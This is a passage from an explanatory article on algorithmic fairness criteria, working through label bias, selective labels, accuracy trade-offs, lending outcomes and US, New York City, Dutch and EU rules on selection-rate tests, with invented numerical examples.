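| Black-sounding name | 30% | 45% |

Discrimination lowers the callback rates for black-sounding names by the same proportion for high-quality and low-quality resumes. The ratio of those rates, 45 to 30, is therefore also the ratio of the shares of applicants in the two groups who deserve a callback. Favouritism lowers both refusal rates for white-sounding names by the same proportion, so their ratio, 32 to 48, is also the ratio of the shares who don't deserve one. Both ratios hold only if 60% of applicants with high-quality resumes and 40% of those with low-quality resumes deserve a callback.

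Employers therefore refuse a quarter of the deserving applicants with black-sounding names and call back a fifth of the undeserving applicants with white-sounding names. Measured against what applicants deserve, the employers' true positive rate is 75% for black-sounding names and 100% for white-sounding names. If the callbacks were used as the labels, both rates would be 100%.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a 2004 audit study of 4,870 resumes, in which resumes with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with black-sounding names 6.45%. They estimated that 1.6% of all decisions differed from the deserved one (95% confidence interval 0.85% to 2.36%). In most of these errors, employers refused applicants with black-sounding names. For a cluster of 100 to 200 applicants, almost all seeking jobs as sales representatives, they estimated that employers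 would refuse a deserving applicant with a black-sounding name about 60% of the time.

In simulations where the assumptions held, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true error rate about 95% of the time. When 10% of cases violated the one-way assumption, this fell to 85% with 2,000 people and 84% with 4,000, so doubling the sample did not help. The assumption about resume quality is also questionable because employers can see the extra experience and skills on a better resume and may discriminate less against stronger applicants. The first assumption takes people's characteristics as given, so the method can't detect injustice that shaped those characteristics, such as bad schooling.

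### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A label can be free of recording errors and still mislead. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

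The algorithm predicted the cost of care. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They compared patients with the same score rather than true positive rates, but an invented example shows how a test for equal opportunity could miss the problem. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients are equally ill, and 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients have high costs. A model that predicts high costs perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups when cost is the label. But it identifies only 60% of the ill Black patients and 80% of the ill white patients, a 20-point gap that more accurate cost records wouldn't reveal.

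Demographic parity would have been no better. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those receiving extra help, so the algorithm selected them at about one and a half times the rate for white patients. Equalizing the rates would have taken help away from Black patients, who were already getting too little.

When the right label is unavailable, an auditor needs to know whether a result for the recorded label also holds for the construct. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, answer this for a criterion called *sufficiency*, which extends predictive parity to scores. It requires that, among people with the same score, the same share of each group has a positive label. The answer depends on the causal diagram:

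| Causal diagram | What a test on the label establishes about the construct |
|---|---|
| The construct causes the label, and group membership affects the label only through the construct | Failing on the label proves failure on the construct; passing proves nothing without further assumptions |
| The label causes the construct, and group membership affects the construct only through the label | Passing on the label proves a pass on the construct; failing proves nothing without further assumptions |
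| Either diagram with a separate link between group membership and the second variable | Nothing without further assumptions |

In the health care case, illness causes cost, but race also affects cost through access to care, so the bottom row applies. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (2025) proves that scores made to satisfy sufficiency on biased labels must violate it on the true labels. A second label that race does not affect in this way, perhaps a laboratory measurement, could expose the problem.

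These results don't carry over to equal opportunity. In the earlier example where the records counted a tenth of the unqualified people in each group as qualified, the first diagram was correct and the model treated both groups equally, but the test still showed a gap of 14 points. The earlier correction for equal opportunity works if only the construct and group membership affect the label, and the auditor knows w for each group. If the model's features also affect the label directly, the auditor has to know how the errors vary with those features. Mhasawade and colleagues exclude such effects from all the diagrams they consider.

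### Labels only for accepted people

A lender that learns only whether its own borrowers repay might be tempted to test for equal opportunity on those borrowers. The test is worthless, because everyone in the data has a positive decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Ŷ = 1) = 1.

Among approved applicants, the true positive rate is 100% in every group, so the gap is always zero, even if the lender refuses nearly all the good payers in one group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points this out and studies what a lender can do instead.

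One option is to predict the missing labels. Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 applicants, of whom 36 repay, and refuses 60, of whom 24 would have repaid. Its true positive rate is 60% (36 of 60). If a model predicts that only 12 of the refused applicants would have repaid, the measured rate rises to 75% (36 of 48). If it predicts 36, the measured rate falls to 50% (36 of 72). A lender that is too pessimistic about the people it refuses looks fairer to them than it is. Without any assumption about the refused applicants, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%.

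A hospital that records untested patients as healthy makes the same mistake, but it is harder to see because the missing labels look like ordinary negative ones. The errors depend on the features doctors used to decide whom to test.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that predicts the missing labels and gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. It also discourages the lender from separating accepted and refused applicants too sharply, so that the lender keeps learning about people it would otherwise refuse. They tested the method in a simulation based on real credit scores, in which a borrower's score rose after repayment and fell after default. The table shows the average gap in true positive rates and the lender's average funds, which started at 1,000.

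| Lending policy | Gap (percentage points) | Funds |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 38 | 1,625 |
| Three constrained methods using only accepted people's labels | 30 to 41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Constrained method with everyone's true label | 5 | 1,157 |
| Proposed method | 3 | 1,246 |

The constrained methods that used only accepted people's labels did little or nothing to reduce the gap, because the gap they measured was already zero. (The paper's text gives the proposed method's gap as 5 points, but its table gives 3.)

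The method's guarantee requires that every applicant have some chance of approval. A version that always refused the least promising applicants did not meet this requirement but still kept the gap to 5 points. The lender in the example could use the same idea in a simpler check. If it approved a random 10 of the 60 people it would have refused, and 4 repaid, it could estimate that 24 of the 60 would have repaid. An estimate from only 10 people would be rough, and the lender would have to accept some defaults to get it.

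### What demographic parity takes on trust

Valdrighi and colleagues leave demographic parity out of their study because an auditor can calculate selection rates without labels. But the auditor still needs to trust the list of applicants and the record of each person's group.

Discrimination that happens before anyone applies can be missing from the applicant list. Suppose 100 people in each group are interested in a job, but the employer's advertising discourages half of group 1 from applying. If the employer then hires 30 of the 100 applicants from group 0 and 15 of the 50 from group 1, both selection rates are 30%. But the employer has hired 30% of the interested people in group 0 and 15% of those in group 1.

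Demographic parity can also require the wrong decisions when the pool is distorted. In the earlier example, half of the qualified people in group 1 were missing from the data. The best rule satisfied equal opportunity but violated demographic parity, even though every label was correct.

Errors in the group data affect both criteria. Suppose a share e₀ of the people recorded in group 0 belong to group 1, a share e₁ of those recorded in group 1 belong to group 0, and these errors are unrelated to the decisions within each true group. Then

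measured selection gap = real selection gap × (1 − e₀ − e₁).

If 20% of the people recorded in each group actually belong to the other, a gap of 30 percentage points appears to be only 18. A company could therefore appear fairer just by keeping worse records of group membership.

The errors can also exaggerate a gap if they are related to the decisions, which is a risk when an auditor infers people's group from where they live. Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants in one district and 20% in another, regardless of group. All of group 0 and half of group 1 live in the first district, and the rest of group 1 lives in the second. The real selection rates are 40% for group 0 and 30% for group 1. An auditor who assigns everyone in the first district to group 0 and everyone in the second to group 1 would calculate 40% and 20%, doubling the gap.

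When rules or missing records prevent auditors from using people's actual groups, they may still be able to limit unfairness by using inferred ones. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti and colleagues (2025) find that correcting a model's systematic errors across inferred groups can significantly reduce its worst-case unfairness to the true groups.

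## What each criterion costs, and who bears it

When base rates differ between groups, a perfect predictor violates demographic parity, so satisfying parity requires some errors. Equal opportunity doesn't require them, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. How much parity's loss of accuracy matters depends on which labels count as the truth and on what happens to people after the decision.

### The limit on accuracy

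Suppose 50 of 100 people in group 0 and 30 of 100 people in group 1 are qualified. Under demographic parity, a model must select the same number from each group.

| Selected from each group | Fewest possible errors in group 0 | Fewest possible errors in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 20 unqualified people accepted |
| 40 | 10 qualified people rejected | 10 unqualified people accepted |
| 30 | 20 qualified people rejected | None |

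Each option produces at least 20 errors among 200 people, so accuracy can't exceed 90%. Selecting more than 50 or fewer than 30 would produce more errors.

The general proof takes two steps. A group's error rate, e, is the share of its members the model wrongly accepts plus the share it wrongly rejects. The selection rate minus the base rate equals the first share minus the second, so e is at least |q − p|. Under parity both groups have the same q, which gives

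e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

Accuracy averaged over the two groups is 1 − (e₀ + e₁)/2, so

average accuracy ≤ 1 − |p₀ − p₁| / 2.

*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (2018), an earlier version of Yeom and Tschantz's paper on the two assumptions, proves the limit in this form and shows that some rule always reaches it. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the version about errors. It also shows that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the gap (10% in the example), whatever the algorithm and however much data it has.

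Relaxing parity raises the limit on accuracy. In the earlier university example, the groups differed by 20 points in graduation and 15 points in success, so α was 0.75. Demographic parity would limit accuracy in predicting success to 92.5%. If the university set α to 0.5, the limit would rise to 97.5%, by Yeom and Tschantz's formula for partial parity.

Hardt and colleagues wrote that parity "often cripples the utility" of a model, but the limit is only a ceiling on accuracy and doesn't estimate how much accuracy a real model loses under parity. Imperfect models already make errors, and parity may add few. Suppose a model has to accept ten more people from group 1, each with a 45% chance of being qualified. On average, accepting them produces 4.5 correct decisions and rejecting them produces 5.5, so parity adds only one error. The accuracy loss grows as predictions become more certain, and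 a perfect model would lose the full 10 points. Under equal opportunity, the loss instead disappears as predictions approach perfection.

### Why a small group can get all the errors

The limit gives both groups equal weight, but developers usually minimize total errors, which gives the larger group more influence. Suppose group 0 has 900 people and group 1 has 100, with base rates still at 50% and 30%. Selecting 30% of each group would cause at least 180 errors, all in group 0. Selecting 50% of each could cause as few as 20, all in group 1. Overall accuracy could then be 98%, even though the model misclassifies a fifth of the smaller group.

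Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove that when one group makes up more than half of the data, the most accurate model that exactly satisfies parity selects from every group at the majority's rate of positive labels. This is because moving the common selection rate one point away from that rate adds a point of error for the majority and removes at most a point for everyone else.

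The theorem assumes that people's features and group fully determine their labels, though the paper also proves it under a weaker condition. If developers allow some violation of parity, each group's predictions can differ from the majority's label rate, but only in proportion to the violation. When the majority makes up 80% of the data, the difference is at most 1.3 times the permitted violation, as the paper measures it. With a majority of 51%, the multiple is 25.5, so the guarantee is weak when the groups are nearly equal in size.

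This pull towards the majority doesn't always favour the smaller group. In the first section's admissions example, the minority had the higher base rate. With no limit on places, the most accurate model under parity would accept 43.75% of each group. That is about 9 of the 20 minority applicants, even though 15 of them were qualified.

Lei and colleagues propose training for the worst case over a range of group sizes close to the real ones, so that a small group can count for more than its actual share. In their experiments, this left predictions farther from the majority's label rate. Their theorem doesn't apply to equalized odds.

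### Accuracy against which labels?

All these losses depend on what counts as a correct prediction. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in each group are qualified, but the records miss 20 of the 50 in group 1, so they again show base rates of 50% and 30%. A model that copies the records is 100% accurate according to them but 90% accurate in reality. A model that selects exactly the qualified people satisfies parity and is 100% accurate in reality, but 90% accurate according to the records. Parity therefore seems to lower accuracy by 10 points when it actually raises it by 10.

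Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, found this reversal in an experiment. They simulated labels for COMPAS data so that the true labels were independent of the sensitive attribute, then introduced bias into the labels used for training. They trained models that enforced parity to different degrees. The fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the true labels.

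Under the experiment's assumption that "we're all equal", parity can improve accuracy but isn't guaranteed to. Wick and colleagues point out that random decisions also satisfy parity, and they accept that enforcing it could reduce accuracy if the groups really differ.

*How to be fair?* also makes use of the fact that parity needs no labels. Its method learns from a small labelled set while penalizing differences between the groups' average predictions on a larger unlabelled set. The method coped with both biased labels and training samples that misrepresented the population. The paper reports that every other fairness method in the experiment failed on the second problem, so the reversal depends on the type of bias.

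Two later results support the reversal under particular conditions. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* shows that when the best rule for the true data satisfies parity, enforcing parity on biased data can recover that rule if, among other conditions, nobody's chance of a positive label is close to one half. *ABCFair* (2024) compares fairness methods on a dataset about school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. When methods were trained on the biased labels, fairness and accuracy conflicted on the biased test labels but rose together on the unbiased ones. Methods that seemed to make the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who followed the usual practice of choosing a method by its results on biased labels could have picked a poor one.

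Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove more generally, in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, that for any biased dataset of the kind they study, there are ideal distributions on which the fairest model is also the most accurate, even though the same model appears to lose accuracy on the original data. A trade-off in the data therefore doesn't prove that there is one in reality. Whether the real population matches one of the ideal distributions is a factual question about the groups and their labels, which the proof doesn't settle. They also identify conditions under which collecting more data would ease the trade-off in practice.

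### What it costs to remove each causal path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, argue that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict if fairness means removing the influence of group membership along causal paths. They measure a path's *excess loss*, the increase in prediction error from removing the influence along that path. Because this increase can depend on which influences have already been removed, they average it over all six orders of removing the direct, indirect and spurious effects.

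One example is a hypothetical tool for setting the salaries of US government employees, using 2018 census data. Sex is the sensitive attribute, age, race and nationality are confounders, and family status, education and work are mediators. Removing the indirect effect of sex, through the mediators, increased the error most. Removing the direct effect increased it less and substantially narrowed the gap between men and women, which made it the best trade-off of the three.

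The results for COMPAS, in the 2024 preprint of the same paper, had a different pattern:

| Effect removed | Loss in ranking accuracy | Reduction in the gap between racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect (offences and charge) | About 12% | 5 points |
| Spurious (age and sex) | About 6% | 3 points |
| Direct | Negligible | Not reported in the text |

Ranking accuracy here means how reliably the model scores people who reoffend above people who don't. Removing the direct effect of race barely reduced it, which fits the earlier finding that race had almost no direct effect on recorded reoffending. Giving up criminal history reduced accuracy the most, so a court that forbids its influence should expect the largest loss.

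In their preprint, Plečko and Bareinboim say they refute researchers who deny that there is a trade-off, but the two sides mostly measure different things. Plečko and Bareinboim count any departure from the *recorded* outcome as an error. If employers have underpaid women, a tool that corrects for this will predict their recorded salaries less accurately, and this method counts the lost accuracy against the correction. Wick's experiment shows why the same correction might look like an improvement when judged against unbiased labels.

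Their other explanation for the disagreement is more persuasive. They point out that studies finding no trade-off often use calibration or equalized odds, and enforcing equalized odds may reduce accuracy very little when predictions are already good. That finding doesn't carry over to demographic parity.

### What a loan does to the borrower

Accuracy treats a loan to someone who defaults as one error, whatever the default does to that person. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this later effect. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. The scores of people the bank refuses stay the same on average. A loan therefore improves a borrower's expected score if their chance of repaying, r, satisfies

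75 × r > 150 × (1 − r), or r > 2/3.

The bank's standard is stricter. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it will lend only when r is above 80%. Loans to people between these two thresholds would help the borrowers but lose the bank money.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members, whose chances of repaying a loan are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10%, with 20 members at each level. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

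| Share of the group that gets a loan | Chance of repaying among the last 20 borrowers | Their average score change | Average change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12 |
| 60% | 50% | −37.5 | +4.5 |
| 80% | 30% | −82.5 | −12 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of the last column against the first the *outcome curve*. Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends to 20% of the group. The group would gain more if the bank lent to between 20% and 44%. Between 44% and about 65%, the group still gains, but less than without a constraint (*relative harm*). At about 65%, the gains and losses cancel out (*stagnation*), and above that the group's average score falls (*active harm*).

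A bank that maximizes profit never causes active harm in this model, because every profitable loan also improves the borrower's expected score. A fairness criterion can produce any of the outcomes, depending on the other group and the size of each group. Suppose 80% of the other group have a 90% chance of repaying and 20% have a 70% chance. The table shows what a profit-maximizing bank would do in the disadvantaged group under each criterion.

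| Disadvantaged group's share of applicants | Demographic parity: share given loans, average score change | Equal opportunity: share given loans, average score change |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20%, +10.5 | 40%, +12 |
| 30% | 40%, +12 | 40%, +12 |
| 20% | 60%, +4.5 | 60%, +4.6 |
| 10% | 80%, −12 | 60%, +4.6 |

When the disadvantaged group is small, lending to more of its members costs the bank little, so the bank satisfies parity by raising that group's approval rate to match the other group's. Lei and colleagues describe the same shift towards the majority, and here it does harm. When the disadvantaged group makes up 55% of applicants, the bank satisfies parity by cutting lending to the other group from 80% to 20%. The disadvantaged group gains nothing, and many people in the other group who would have repaid are denied loans.

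Equal opportunity does at least as well as parity in every row, but that isn't a general rule. Liu and colleagues found cases where parity helps and equal opportunity harms, as well as the reverse. They prove that equal opportunity is the safer choice under certain conditions, one of which is that the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with one shifted lower by a fixed amount.

Equal opportunity can also lead a bank to lend *less* to the disadvantaged group than it would without a constraint. This can happen when chances of repaying vary widely within that group. Suppose 30 of its 100 members have a 95% chance of repaying and 70 have a 5% chance. In the other group, 60 have an 85% chance and 40 have a 60% chance. The unconstrained bank lends to 30% of the first group and 60% of the second, but its true positive rates are 89% and 68%. Unless the first group makes up more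 than about 83% of applicants, the cheapest way for the bank to equalize these rates is to cut lending in the first group from 30% to 23%. Demographic parity never reduces lending to the disadvantaged group when the bank already selects that group at a lower rate.

Liu and colleagues also ran the model on the 2003 credit scores used by Hardt's group, with black borrowers as 18% of the population and white borrowers as 82%. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, parity lowered black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered their average score, because the bank was too cautious to lend to many people who would default.

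### How far the lending results reach

The gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are modelling choices, and the results depend on them. The model also covers only one round of lending and, in its basic form, treats a refusal as harmless. Someone refused a loan for a car they need to get to work may be worse off even if their credit score doesn't change. The paper explains how to include such harms, which would strengthen the case for lending more.

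Measurement error also strengthens that case. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends to too few people in that group under every policy. A criterion that raises the group's selection rate can then raise it further before it stops helping the group and starts harming it.

Hu and Chen (2018) reached a different conclusion about the long term. According to Liu and colleagues, they modelled a labour market in which workers pass through temporary jobs before permanent ones, and found that requiring parity only in the temporary jobs led to an equitable outcome in the permanent market. The lending model covers only one round, so a loan in it can't change a borrower's prospects the way a temporary job can change a worker's. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) cites the lending model as showing that fixed criteria, and parity especially, can leave a protected group worse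 off in the long term, but a one-round model gives limited support for that claim.

Liu and colleagues suggest an alternative to both criteria. The bank decides how much profit it is willing to give up, then lends to the disadvantaged group in whatever way most raises that group's average score. In the first example, that means lending to 40% of the group, if the bank can afford it. The bank needs an accurate forecast of how a loan affects the people who receive it, but it doesn't need to compare the two groups.

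### Who pays

The costs fall on the decision maker, on qualified people who are refused, or on people who are accepted and later harmed.

| | Decision maker | Qualified people refused | People accepted and later harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | No added cost | Often more in the group that the model predicts worse | Few, if the decision maker's standard is stricter than the applicants' own |
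| Demographic parity | Loses accuracy when base rates differ, even with perfect predictions | More in the group with the higher base rate, if the common selection rate is below it | More in the group with the lower base rate, if the common selection rate is above it |
| Equal opportunity | Pays for poor predictions, but less as they improve | The same share in each group | More in the group that the model predicts worse |
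| Removing a causal path | Loses the information the path carried | People whose ability shows mainly through that path | People whose risk shows mainly through that path |

The entries for parity assume that the labels are accurate. If the records wrongly mark some qualified people in one group as unqualified, some of the applicants whose acceptance looks like a mistake will succeed, and accepting them harms nobody.

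When the number of places is fixed, the decision maker may lose nothing. In the first section's admissions example, choosing parity over equal opportunity did not reduce the university's accuracy, but two qualified minority applicants lost their places.

Each criterion also leaves the decision maker some choice about who bears the burden. In the example with 50 and 30 qualified people, an employer choosing whom to interview could select 50 from each group to avoid refusing anyone qualified. A lender might select only 30 from each, to avoid leaving 20 people with debts they can't repay.

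## Which criterion laws, regulators and auditors use

Official tests for discrimination usually compare selection rates. A regulator rarely knows which rejected applicants would have done the job well, but it can count how many people from each group applied and how many were selected. These tests use the same figures as demographic parity, but most treat unequal rates as a reason to investigate and don't require the rates to be equal.

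### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test is the four-fifths rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four US federal agencies adopted together. Under this rule, the agencies generally see evidence of *adverse impact* when the selection rate for a group defined by race, sex or ethnicity is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

Suppose 120 men and 60 women take an employer's test, and the employer hires 48 of the men and 15 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 25%, so the *impact ratio* is 25 / 40 = 62.5%, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The employer would have had to hire at least 20 women to meet it.

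The guidelines let agencies depart from the 80% threshold in either direction. Agencies can disregard a ratio below 80% if it rests on very small numbers. For example, if an employer hires four of ten men and one of five women, the ratio is 50%, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 100%. Agencies can also act on a ratio above 80% if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 90%, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

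The result also depends on which outcome the agency counts. If 95% of men and 85% of women pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 89%, which satisfies the rule, but women fail three times as often as men.

### What the employer can answer

Failing the four-fifths test doesn't by itself make an employer liable. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban extends to *disparate impact*, which the Congressional Research Service (2025), in *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?*, defines as disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a seemingly neutral policy, whatever the intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, sets out the three steps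 of a claim:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Suppose the employer in the first example is hiring electricians, and its test asks applicants to read wiring diagrams. If the employer can show that people with higher scores make fewer mistakes at work, it can keep the test despite the 62.5% ratio, unless another test works as well with a smaller gap. Title VII also doesn't require employers to give any group preferential treatment because of a statistical imbalance.

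Unlike the first step, the second often needs labels. Under the guidelines, an employer can justify a test by showing that its scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance. But an employer knows how well people perform only if it hired them, so it has a selective labels problem. It can avoid this by instead showing that the test's content is representative of the job, as the wiring diagrams are. Accepting business necessity as a defence also amounts to allowing some causal paths from group membership to the decision.

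The first step requires evidence of a gap and of its cause. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were non-white and most workers in other jobs were white. The Supreme Court ruled that the workers also had to identify the hiring practice responsible for the gap.

Title VII also restricts how an employer can close a gap. Since 1991 it has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, according to race or sex. An employer therefore can't use separate thresholds to reach demographic parity or, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, equal opportunity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence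 that using them would have made it liable.

### US disparate-impact law in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, but the underlying statute and court decisions remain in force. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to end the government's reliance on disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the Justice Department, the order's rationale is that such liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

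Federal agencies then took several steps:

- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped pursuing complaints based only on disparate impact. Where a complaint also alleges intentional discrimination, staff investigate only that part, as Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact* reports.
- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, objects in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) that the department did so without taking public comment.
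- In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, later removed references to them from its own hiring rules.
- In July 2026 the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, according to the National Law Review.
- By August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission had also given up disparate-impact cases, as Law360 reported in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
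- In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat criminal records, which Colvin (2026) describes in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The Uniform Guidelines may be rescinded next. By October the EEOC had sent a rescission proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

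The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the guidelines push employers to hire by race. An employer with a large gap in selection rates has to justify its test in a study with up to 34 "essential" items of documentation, and it may find it cheaper to adjust its hiring until the gap disappears. The guidelines create this incentive even though their four-fifths rule doesn't require equal selection rates.

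Beyond simplifying the paperwork, the opinion would let an employer defend any practice that is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and it presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related. The Supreme Court struck down both requirements in *Griggs*. According to the opinion, that case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. On this reading, unequal selection rates matter only as evidence that an employer probably meant to discriminate.

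The opinion relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed a similar kind of liability in voting law. The Court hasn't applied that reasoning to Title VII. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. Workers can still sue employers themselves, and courts still cite the Uniform Guidelines, according to a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. An employer that relied on the opinion could therefore still lose in court. Former agency leaders have called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

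Supreme Court decisions still allow disparate-impact claims over housing and age discrimination at work, and the opinion states that it doesn't address age. Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. New York and New Jersey recently wrote disparate impact into their laws, as Gurrieri (2026) reports in *Feds, States' Disparate Impact Split Adds Compliance Wrinkle*.

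Selection-rate tests also depend on group data, which may become scarcer. Since 1966 the EEOC has required larger private employers to report the race and sex of their workforce every year. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement, and it took comments until 24 August (EEOC, 2026). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify, while critics said the agency would lose an important tool for finding patterns of discrimination (Olson and Savage, 2026). The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, but they can help identify where to look for possible discrimination.

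### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must obtain an independent audit within the year before using such a tool and publish a summary that includes the impact ratios. The audit reports these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

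For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The employer in the first example would publish 1.00 for men and 0.625 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep using the tool, although someone might cite the published numbers in a lawsuit. The law doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool predicts job performance.

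Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can miss a gap among the top candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

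The law has also produced few published figures. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

### Comparing shares in the Netherlands

Dutch investigators often compare a group's share of the people an agency selects for checks with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires this comparison when it assesses profiling for indirect discrimination. The two shares are equal if and only if the agency selects members of the group at the same rate as everyone else. In this case, people want to avoid being selected.

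DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. It used a risk profile to choose whom to check for false claims. The profile included type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. It didn't include migration background, but investigators found that students with a non-European migration background were overrepresented among those checked. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination.

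Bargh and colleagues don't dispute that finding, but they warn against drawing conclusions from such a comparison without examining base rates. In an invented example, an agency pays grants to 10,000 students, of whom 2,000 have a migration background. It checks 520 students, including 200 from that group. The group makes up 20% of the students but 38% of those checked. The table shows two situations that could produce this result.

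| | Other students | Migration background, if false claims are more common | Migration background, if false claims are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students making false claims | 200 of 8,000 = 2.5% | 200 of 2,000 = 10% | 50 of 2,000 = 2.5% |
| Share of them checked | 164 of 200 = 82% | 164 of 200 = 82% | 41 of 50 = 82% |
| Share of honest students checked | 156 of 7,800 = 2% | 36 of 1,800 = 2% | 159 of 1,950 ≈ 8% |
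| Share of all students checked | 320 of 8,000 = 4% | 200 of 2,000 = 10% | 200 of 2,000 = 10% |

The comparison of shares can't show whether the group's honest students are more likely to face a check than other honest students. They are four times as likely if false claims are equally common inside and outside the group, but no more likely if false claims are more common in the group.

Equal shares can be misleading too. As shown earlier, when groups have different base rates, a useful model that selects them equally often must have unequal error rates. Bargh and colleagues therefore want investigators to estimate base rates before relying on comparisons of shares. They also want legal frameworks that recommend these comparisons to cover errors more fully.

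Their advice is sound but hard to follow, because an agency usually learns about false claims only from the students it checks. If it has mostly checked one group, its records will contain more false claims from that group even if both groups make them at the same rate. Checking a random sample of students would give a better estimate of each group's rate.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias but doesn't specify whether to compare selection rates, true positive rates or something else. High-risk systems include tools for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, or to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also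 take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases.

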